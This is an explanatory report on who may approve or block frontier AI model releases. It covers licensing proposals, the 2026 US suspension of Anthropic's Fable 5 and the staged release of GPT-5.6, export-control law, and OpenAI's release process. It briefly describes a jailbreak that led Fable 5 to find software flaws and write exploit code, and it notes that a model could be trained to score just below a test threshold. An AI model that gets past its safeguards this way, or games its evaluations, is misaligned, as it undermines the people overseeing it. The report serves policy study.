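# Distributing approval rights over frontier AI model releases among several bodies

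## What it means to approve a model release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Only a few companies build them. A finished model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it behaves. People outside the company can use the model only after someone decides to let them.

The developer's managers and board, outside organisations that test models, government agencies, courts and sometimes other states may have a say in whether a model is released. They all face the question posed in *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the American think tank Third Way: "Is this model safe to release?" A body holds an approval right if its consent counts towards permission. It holds a veto if it can stop the release whatever the others decide. A scheme may require the consent of every body,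 or of only some number of them. In the United States, no federal statute yet requires any body's consent. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the rules in late 2026, described the federal safeguards as largely voluntary and the bills for mandatory review as not yet law.

### The stages of a release

Releasing a model means making it available outside its developer, through a limited preview, general availability or downloadable weights. An approval scheme can also require consent earlier, before the developer trains the model or lets its own staff use it. These stages differ most in how far a mistake can be undone.

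The main reason to act as early as training is the risk of theft. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) points out that a model can leak or be stolen before any deployment, and a licence that covers only deployment then comes too late. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for licensing AI in the United States, explains that whoever obtains the weights is in the same position as if they had trained the model themselves, without having spent hundreds of millions of dollars. Theft is also irreversible, whereas a stopped training run can be resumed with a loss of time and computing.

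The next stage is internal use, in which developers use new models for their own research, including the research that produces the next model. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, asked Congress in November 2026 to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to train its successors, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Anthropic planned to try a wait of 14 days, according to InfoCom's Greek report on the proposal, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A company can withdraw a model from its staff at once, but it cannot easily remove what the model has already contributed to a successor.

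In a limited preview, the developer chooses the users, knows who they are and can end their access. Sexton recommends that defenders of critical infrastructure get access first, so that they can prepare before others get the same capabilities.

General availability opens the model to anyone through a website or a programming interface, while the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can still switch the service off. Anthropic's Fable 5 went offline worldwide in June 2026 after an export-control directive from the US government, which later lifted the restriction. Switching off the service does not undo harm that users have already done or take back what they have learned about the model. *Certified Safe* cites work in which researchers recovered part of the weights of proprietary models just by querying them.

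Nobody can recall published model weights the way regulators can recall a physical product. In 1937, the S.E. Massengill Company shipped 633 crates of a poisonous liquid medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all of its inspectors and chemists, who collected the remaining 234 gallons, but by then more than 100 people had died. Inspectors cannot collect a file, because every download is a complete working copy that its holder can copy again, train further and strip of its safeguards. Reviewers deciding whether to approve publication therefore have to test both the model the developer gives them and what a determined user could turn it into.

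Approval of publication is final, while a refusal at any stage or approval of a preview can be reconsidered later. This is a reason to ask for much stronger evidence before approving publication.

### Five powers over a model

News reports that a government will "review" a model can refer to any of five powers, which differ greatly in strength.

The weakest power is the right to be informed. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but as Tam describes these duties, none of them depends on an official's consent.

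A body with the power to test gets access to the model. OpenAI agreed in June 2026 to give the US government this access before release, under an executive order that Dent (2026) described as voluntary in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*. A tester using an ordinary interface sees only the model's answers, but one with the weights can repeat any experiment the developer could run. *Certified Safe* calls for this deeper access. The power to test does not by itself allow a body to stop a release, even if it finds a danger.

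An adviser can make a recommendation to whoever decides. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, private auditors would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce about an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary, not the auditor, could then suspend the model.

The FDA has the power to refuse medicines, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has the same power over aircraft. A firm may not sell the product until the agency approves it. The firm bears the burden of proof and has to show through experiments that the product is safe.

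A regulator uses its recall power after a product is released, as in 2024, when the FAA grounded all Boeing 737-9 MAX aircraft pending inspections. *Certified Safe* argues that a regulator that can force recalls also controls releases, which makes it "an approval regulator in all but name", because no firm would launch a product it expected to have recalled. The argument is sound for a model that stays on the developer's computers, provided that the regulator acts quickly and the penalty outweighs what the developer would gain from a few weeks on the market. It fails for published weights, because copies will have spread before the regulator orders a withdrawal.

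### False approval and false refusal

Reviewers can wrongly release a model (a false approval) or wrongly hold one back (a false refusal). *Certified Safe* describes the quality of a test by its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of compliant models that the test passes, so the rate of false refusals is one minus sensitivity. Specificity is the share of non-compliant models that the test fails, so the rate of false approvals is one minus specificity.

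An example with invented numbers shows why lowering one error usually raises the other. Suppose that 100 models come up for review, of which 80 are safe and 20 dangerous, and that reviewers give each a safety score. The scores overlap, because some safe models look bad in tests and some dangerous ones look good. The reviewers can only choose where to put the pass mark:

| | Safe models that pass | Dangerous models that pass | False refusals | False approvals |
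|---|---|---|---|---|
| High pass mark | 75% | 5% | 20 | 1 |
| Low pass mark | 95% | 30% | 4 | 6 |

Which mark is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose each false approval causes a loss of *A* and each false refusal a loss of *R*. The total loss is *A* + 20*R* with the high mark and 6*A* + 4*R* with the low mark, so the high mark is better whenever *A* is more than 3.2 times *R*. *A* may be thousands of times *R* if the danger is a biological weapon, but the answer is much less clear if the danger is a somewhat higher rate of ordinary fraud. Requiring more bodies to consent has a similar effect to raising the mark.

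Reducing both kinds of error at once requires better evidence. A test that passed 95% of the safe models and only 5% of the dangerous ones would leave 4 false refusals and 1 false approval. But evidence takes time to gather, and holding back a safe model in the meantime amounts to a temporary false refusal. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in an industry where, by his account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Agencies often take far longer than that. Sexton warns that the FDA can take years or even decades to act, and cites a sunscreen ingredient that the agency approved in 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia.

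The same person can sensibly want a strict approval standard for one product and a looser one for another. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that government should have the power to block or reverse the release of models that pose unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research. He also asked drug regulators, whose process typically takes seven to eight years per candidate, to drop some of their scepticism, because he expects AI to produce drugs that are safer and work more often. These positions are consistent if wrongly approving a frontier model is exceptionally harmful and if dangerous drug candidates become rarer. Both conditions are forecasts, and they come from the head of a company with a commercial interest in the outcome. He also conceded the standard objection to any such power over releases, that regulators often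 lack the information to make the right decision.

### What a veto rests on

A legal veto binds every developer, including those that would not accept it voluntarily. A developer that is refused approval can also appeal on the basis of the written standard and the procedure that the agency had to follow.

A contract can give a private party a similar power. For example, a developer could promise an investor or cloud supplier that it will not release a model without their consent. A court would enforce the promise if the investor or supplier asked, but the two sides can also agree to drop it, and outsiders usually have no right to object.

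Company policy is weaker still, because those who adopt a rule can repeal it. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. The company made that decision itself and had the power to end the pause. According to InfoCom, Amodei himself has argued that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

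Pressure is the hardest of the four to identify. A government without a statutory veto may still hold export controls, procurement contracts and powers of investigation, and a developer that depends on its goodwill may prefer not to risk their use. If developers need official consent in practice though no law requires it, the result is de facto licensing. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, listed whether the American review scheme was truly voluntary as an open question. Sexton goes further and calls a standing government veto "already the status quo". His main evidence is the directive against Fable 5, which followed a tip from another company about a way around the model's safeguards. That episode proves that officials can take a model off the market at short notice, but it is weaker evidence that developers routinely ask permission.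 It also illustrates the problem with this kind of veto, because although the directive had a legal form, the administration neither explained its decision nor said what had changed when it lifted the restrictions.

### The licensing proposals of 2023 and "Certified Safe"

The legal scholar Andrew Tutt wrote of "an FDA for algorithms" in 2017. The idea reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, appeared before a US Senate subcommittee. He suggested licences and tests "for development and release of AI models above a threshold of capabilities" (The Washington Times, 2023). The law firm Pillsbury, in its account of the hearing, gave the ability to help create novel biological agents as an example of such a threshold. Altman's proposed agency could also revoke licences, as The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) reported, so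 one body would hold the powers of refusal and recall. Senator Lindsey Graham wanted only certified systems to be allowed to operate.

Anderljung and colleagues were more cautious two months later. They thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where other regulation seemed inadequate, and warned that applying it to the models of 2023 could burden developers more than the danger warranted. Political interest then faded for a time. When Altman testified again in May 2025, he emphasized innovation, and Fortune (2025) described his testimony as "worlds away" from that of 2023.

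In between, in August 2024, *Certified Safe* turned the idea into a procedure. Its model is the way the FAA certifies a new type of aircraft, and its regulator is a hypothetical Federal AI Administration. The developer passes through five phases, with gates between them that only the agency can open:

1. **Ideation.** The developer reports how much computation it plans to use. As a rule, only models above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations go further.
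2. **Before training.** The developer applies for authorisation to train. It submits the design, a timetable, forecasts of the model's abilities at intermediate points, and its safety and security measures. A board of independent experts and agency officials checks them.
3. **Training.** The agency compares the model's actual abilities with the forecasts, and the board can halt the run if they race ahead. Meanwhile the two sides draw up a "certification basis", the list of requirements for deployment, and a plan of experiments to show that the model meets each one.
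4. **Showing compliance.** The developer runs the experiments and argues its case, and the agency repeats a sample of them. If the agency is satisfied it issues a deployment card that sets out the permitted conditions of use. Any other deployment is illegal.
5. **After deployment.** The developer reports incidents and helps to repeat the tests of capability. The agency inspects, and can suspend or revoke the certificate.

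This design requires several approvals at different times, but one agency grants all of them. Dividing the approvals among several bodies is a separate choice, and a designer can do both.

The case for the scheme relies on aviation's safety record. American commercial flying had two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. *Certified Safe* acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. The FAA can require a two-engine aircraft to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent at a given point after take-off, and can measure whether it does. Nobody can yet write a list of such requirements that would together establish that a frontier model is safe, or reliably test each item on it. The paper grades both problems as "deep", its term for obstacles that call for significant further work. It gives the same grade to secret internal deployment and to the problem that a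 fixed computing threshold lets through increasingly capable models as methods improve. By late 2023, a model with 7 billion weights outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion.

### Who may hold a power, and what they know and want

Who should hold which power depends largely on each body's information and motives. The bodies that know the most about a model tend to have the most to gain from its release.

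| Body | What it knows | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's management | The most: training data, internal test results, planned uses | A safe product, but also revenue and a lead over rivals; *Certified Safe* expects its tolerance of risk to differ from a regulator's |
| Developer's board or safety committee | What managers and staff report to it | Whatever its mandate sets: returns for owners, a public mission, or both |
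| Independent evaluator | What the developer lets it examine; Sexton expects it to have trouble obtaining classified information | A name for accuracy, and further work from the developers that pay it |
| Government testing agency, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Its own test results and, more easily than private firms, classified intelligence; Sexton judges the American centre's $15 million budget too small for systematic testing | To catch dangerous models, and to escape blame for missing one |
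| Political leadership | Briefings, intelligence, tips from companies | Public safety and national advantage; Sexton fears that it may also favour or punish particular companies |
| Court | The evidence that the parties put before it | A lawful decision, properly reasoned |
| Another state | What the developer or the home government shares, and its own tests | Protection for its population, and access to the model |

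## How release decisions were made in the United States in 2026

Between April and July 2026, the Trump administration held up three releases of frontier models. Officials objected when Anthropic wanted to give more organisations access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. They forced the company to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after launch. They then had OpenAI restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers. The administration issued a legal order only for the withdrawal, and otherwise relied on objections and requests.

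### The dispute over access to Mythos

Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April and chose not to release it to the public. It gave a preview to about 50 companies and organisations that manage critical infrastructure. Later that month it proposed adding roughly 70 more, and administration officials told the company they opposed the plan, according to *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model* (Hindustan Times). *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026) reported that an official confirmed the opposition on 29 April.

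The officials cited security. Unauthorised users from a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the preview, so there was some basis for fearing that more users would mean more leaks. Some officials also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve 120 organisations without hampering the government's own use of the model. This second concern was unrelated to whether the new users could be trusted. The government was reviewing a model it also used as a customer, and it benefited as a customer from keeping the number of users small.

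The officials do not appear to have used any legal power. They had leverage because Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in two court cases that arose from a dispute over military uses of its models, and both sides were trying to ease tensions.

On 2 June, 34 days after the official confirmed the opposition, Anthropic widened access. It added 150 organisations in 15 countries, more than twice as many as it had proposed in April, which brought the total to about 200, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported. It is not clear whether the White House had changed its mind or Anthropic had gone ahead regardless. The White House had a veto in practice if Anthropic waited for its consent, but otherwise the officials had only given advice.

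### Executive Order 14409

Meanwhile, the administration was working on a general procedure. In early May it agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to review their most powerful models before they went on sale, according to Newswav's *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model*. A presidential order formalizing the policy stalled because people in the White House disagreed about it. Trump postponed a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start. Less than two weeks later, on 2 June, he quietly signed a revised order, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

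The May draft of the executive order gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), which compares the two versions, also found that the signed order added the Secretary of Commerce to the list of officials to consult.

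The published text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), includes the administration's reasons. Trump wrote that advanced AI makes the country stronger but raises new national security considerations, and that he did not want to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". He gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design a voluntary procedure, in consultation with White House officials and the Commerce Department. It works as follows:

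1. Officials develop classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic intelligence, determines how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government has to protect the developer's secrets.
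4. The developer and the government choose together which trusted partners get early access, with the aim of strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, not to the public, and the order sets no limit on how long those partners may have exclusive access. A developer that took part in every step could therefore wait much longer than 30 days before releasing the model to the public.

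The order gives nobody the power to approve or refuse a release. It gives the government the power to test models and a say in who receives early access, but it has no rule for what happens if officials find a danger and the developer wants to go ahead. Section 3(c) states that the section does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

That denial applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves whatever authority the law already gives to each department. The Commerce Department therefore kept its power over exports. Under section 5, the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not rely on section 3(c) to sue if an official asked for more than the order allows.

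### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order and well before the procedure existed. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a few partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack.

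Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers before launch to attack the model's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. It said that none of them had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour.

Accounts differ on whether the government objected to the launch. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, reports that the authorities raised no objection when Anthropic announced its plans. But according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Both accounts could be true if different offices were involved,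 or if the request to pause came after launch. There was not yet a procedure for recording the government's answer before a launch.

The government then learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one of them. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence from his department before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

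The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone worldwide. Transformer argues that the government knew this would happen and wanted the model off the market for Americans too.

The administration gave several reasons. Lutnick wrote that there was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models or have them diverted to their use, Freifeld reported for Reuters from a copy of the letter. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce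 Department, defended the decision before a House committee in July. When a member asked whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter, Kessler would not say, but he insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said technical assessment was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

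Each of these reasons implies a different condition for making the models available again. If the danger is diversion to foreign armies, the developer needs to know who its users are. If government systems are not ready, only time and work by the government will help. If the problem is a jailbreak, the developer can repair the safeguard. Anthropic could do little about the first two problems on short notice, and it eventually repaired the safeguard.

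Anthropic complied with the directive but disputed the grounds for it. It wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that essentially amounted to asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It argued that no company can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases. It also repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

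### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. He cited a regulation on military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, and a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation applies to specific countries, whereas the directive covered foreigners from every country.

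A harder problem for the government is that using a model may not be an export. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 only sends questions over the internet and gets answers, and never receives the model's weights, design or source code. The Bureau itself wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

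The government would probably reply that users can copy a model by distillation, which means sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. With much effort, engineers can work out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules exempt the runnable version from deemed exports. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model a controlled release if the possibility of recovering source code does not do so for software.

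The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another legal basis for the directive, which is that an individual answer from a model might be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter targeted the models and did not mention particular answers. Harvard Law Review calls the directive's legal backing "novel and uncertain", and the company Legion Legaltech challenged it in court on 23 June. The government dropped the controls a week later, so a court may never rule on whether they were legal.

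In Rep. Liccardo's office's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), dated 18 June, members of Congress also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology for control. Kessler told the House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary. He said that the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but that the Bureau does not need their formal sign-off for an "is informed" letter. Lutnick had cited both the regulation and the Act, and whether Kessler is right depends on which of them was the directive's legal basis.

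However the legal questions are resolved, the rules made it easier to stop the models than to permit them. The Commerce Department could impose the licence requirement alone, but if Anthropic had applied for a licence, three other departments would have helped review the application.

### How the suspension ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials repeatedly over the following two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick allowed the company to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of American organisations, including their foreign employees. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes the terms. The model with the weaker safeguards came back first, which makes sense if the main concern was who would use it, because Anthropic and the government knew every organisation on the list.

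Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had switched it off. In his letter, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. The promise about future models went well beyond the flaw that had set off the dispute. Lutnick also posted that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

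The main technical change was a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99 percent of cases, but Fable 5 now flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Reviewers who set a pass mark for whole models face the same trade-off.

The gain in safety was small by Anthropic's own account. The company tested eight other models, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. It also wrote that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's summary of the CAISI researchers' conclusions is accurate, the body to which Kessler attributed the government's assessments thought well of the safeguards in place when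 Lutnick issued the directive.

Anthropic drew the lesson that neither companies nor governments had an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four measures:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack;
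- how easily someone could find or obtain it.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first measure. Such a scale would have given Lutnick and the company something specific to argue about in June. But the firms drafting the scale all sell AI models or access to them, so a government that adopted it would want to choose its own score for intervening.

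Anthropic also made commitments beyond the executive order. For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised designated government partners expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power for their research. In return, it asked for durable, transparent rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

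### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone at once, and was preparing the launch while Fable 5 was still offline. On 26 June it instead released the model only to a small group of partners, about 20 according to a Bloomberg report relayed in The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, named after the most capable of the model's three versions, that it limited the release at the government's request.

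The request came out of talks with two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. OpenAI said publicly only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during the preview, according to The Decoder, which cites The Information.

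The administration wanted to give American intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hostile governments and criminals could use GPT-5.6. Kundu reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* that officials feared cyberattacks on public and military infrastructure and misuse by foreign forces. The criteria a customer had to meet were unclear.

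The two White House offices could not settle the matter for OpenAI on their own. The Information reported that after OpenAI shared its plans for the limited release with senior officials, Lutnick called Altman and warned him against going ahead without sign-off from more agencies. OpenAI then did not know how many approvals it needed, or from whom. Two weeks earlier, Lutnick had withdrawn Fable 5 without needing any other department's sign-off. A single body could thus block a model, while the number of bodies needed to approve one could grow during negotiations.

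OpenAI accepted the delay but objected publicly. It called the preview a short-term step and the strongest path to broader availability, according to CNA's *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. It was concerned that such a process would keep advanced tools from developers, businesses, cybersecurity professionals and international partners. The company wrote that this kind of government access should not become "the long-term default", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*. Altman said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but that he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

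On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. That was 12 days after the preview began, close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had hoped for.

### The secret framework

Trump's 60-day deadline for designing the voluntary procedure passed on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official confirmed that the administration had finalised the procedure and would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The administration has not published it. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to the text, and whether participating developers may also share their models with foreign governments.

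The NSA has good reason to keep the details of its tests secret. An adversary who knew exactly what the agency tests for could learn what American officials fear most, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. This reasoning does not apply to the deadlines, the names of the agencies that must consent, or a developer's options if it disagrees. Companies planning to build a frontier model need to know these things, as do courts and legislators who want to check how officials use their power.

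Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether or how the framework governed the September launches of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. On 4 October, Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force with a 120-day mandate.

### The claim that this amounts to licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner for the Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. Conner treats the directive against Fable 5 as an implicit threat to every developer, and OpenAI's compliance two weeks later as the result. He also argues that the directive starkly contradicts the executive order. Legally, this goes too far, because the order left existing export powers alone. But a developer that read section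 3(c) of the order in early June would have had little reason to expect the directive ten days later.

Kessler's testimony is stronger evidence than the sequence of events, because he described the threat himself. When a congressman asked what would compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, answered that companies now know the Bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if they ignore the procedure in the June order. The procedure is therefore voluntary only in a very limited sense, since he described export controls as the consequence of not taking part.

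The administration can reply that the order and its public statements describe cooperation, that OpenAI agreed to a request, and that the holds on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 each lasted less than three weeks. It can also defend the lack of formal rules on the grounds of speed, since Lutnick acted three days after Fable 5 launched and could hardly have done so if he had first had to write a regulation. Asked whether his agency should spend more effort writing rules in advance, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

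Some critics accept much of this. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. Transformer agrees that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight and that companies should not decide alone what risks society bears. But it objects that officials acted without a formal testing process or agreed thresholds, and only after customers had come to depend on the model. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of general rules. Several critics also suspect that the administration's quarrel with Anthropic influenced the action.

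The launch of GPT-5.6 fits the definition of de facto licensing well, because OpenAI wanted an open release, held it back at the government's request, and waited for a go-ahead. Anthropic's promise to work with the government on future releases also supports the label. Anthropic's expansion of access to Mythos in June is weaker evidence, since the company may have acted without the government's consent. The label therefore fits Anthropic's and OpenAI's most cyber-capable models in the summer of 2026. It is unclear whether it also fits other developers, or models that are dangerous for reasons other than their cyber capabilities.

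Anthropic and OpenAI had to find out during the negotiations whom they needed to satisfy and how, which is unusual for licensing. An aircraft maker, by contrast, knows which agency decides and what it has to prove, and can appeal if the agency refuses.

### What the delays did for safety

The table counts the days from each official objection or restriction to wider access or the reported go-ahead.

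| Case | Who blocked it | Instrument | Stated reason | Delay | What changed before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider access to Mythos | White House officials | Private objection; no known legal order | Security; enough computing power for the government's own use | 34 days (29 April to 2 June) | Unclear; Anthropic then added 150 organisations instead of 70 |
| Fable 5 | Commerce Department | Export licence requirement | Diversion to foreign military intelligence; jailbreak; unprepared government systems | 19 days (12 June to 1 July) | A new classifier; promises on monitoring and future releases |
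| Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | The same directive | The same | 14 days for listed American organisations; 18 until the controls ended | A government-approved list of users, then the same promises |
| GPT-5.6 | Two White House offices, with a warning from the Commerce Secretary | Request | Time to identify cyber and military threats | 12 days (26 June to 8 July) | More testing with partners; no known change to the model |

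These delays are short by the standards of drug or aircraft regulation, and even shorter than the 90 days in the May draft. But counting days leaves out other harms, such as the disruption to businesses that had built products on Fable 5 and lost it without warning on a Friday evening.

The effect of the delays is much harder to determine. We would need to know what attackers would have done with Fable 5 during those 19 days to call its suspension a false refusal or its original launch a false approval. The model had been public for three days when the directive arrived, and Anthropic wrote that it had received no reports of a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. But three days is a short trial, and a company may not learn of a successful attack until much later.

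Anthropic's comparison with eight other models is better evidence, because anyone with access to them and to the Amazon report could repeat it. If it holds up, attackers using that technique lost very little when Fable 5 was taken offline, since they could have used one of the other models. The comparison does not cover jailbreaks that nobody had yet found. The government may have had intelligence that pointed to a larger danger, but it has not published its evaluation. It also has not disclosed whether the intelligence agencies found any threat during the 12 days when they and a few partners had GPT-5.6 largely to themselves.

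The delays may have helped by giving defenders time to repair flaws the model found while only they had access to it. Measuring this benefit would require knowing how many serious vulnerabilities the partners fixed during each preview, and how many of those vulnerabilities attackers would otherwise have exploited. Only the partners and the agencies could supply the first number, and the second could only be estimated.

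The three disputes also became public because something went wrong between a company and the government. Officials may have reviewed other models and let them through without complaint, or persuaded a developer to drop a release before anyone outside heard of it. Without a count of those cases, nobody can work out how often review delays a model, let alone how often it stops a dangerous one.

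## Giving a developer's own safety bodies the power to stop a release

Whenever officials objected to a release in 2026, the developer had already approved it. For most releases, the developer's decision is the only one that counts. The large developers publish policies on how they decide, and OpenAI has given a committee the power to stop a launch. How effective such a power is depends on who appoints the committee's members, what evidence they see and who can overrule them.

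### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping a novice produce a known biological weapon. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model without sufficient safeguards. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards during development as well.

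The decision on a release goes through these steps:

1. OpenAI runs automated tests on the model and compiles the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper study first, including tests by outside experts.
3. If the model has crossed one, a Safeguards Report lists the ways it could cause severe harm, the protection against each, and the risk that remains.
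4. The group recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or recommends stronger safeguards or narrower conditions of use.
5. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no veto. The chief executive or his designate chooses its chair and appoints its members for one-year terms. Under the company's framework, they can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so it cannot delay a launch by withholding a recommendation. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* noted that the framework does not name the members. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive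 information. This gives the group some informal protection, because a chief executive who overrules it has to expect that his staff will find out.

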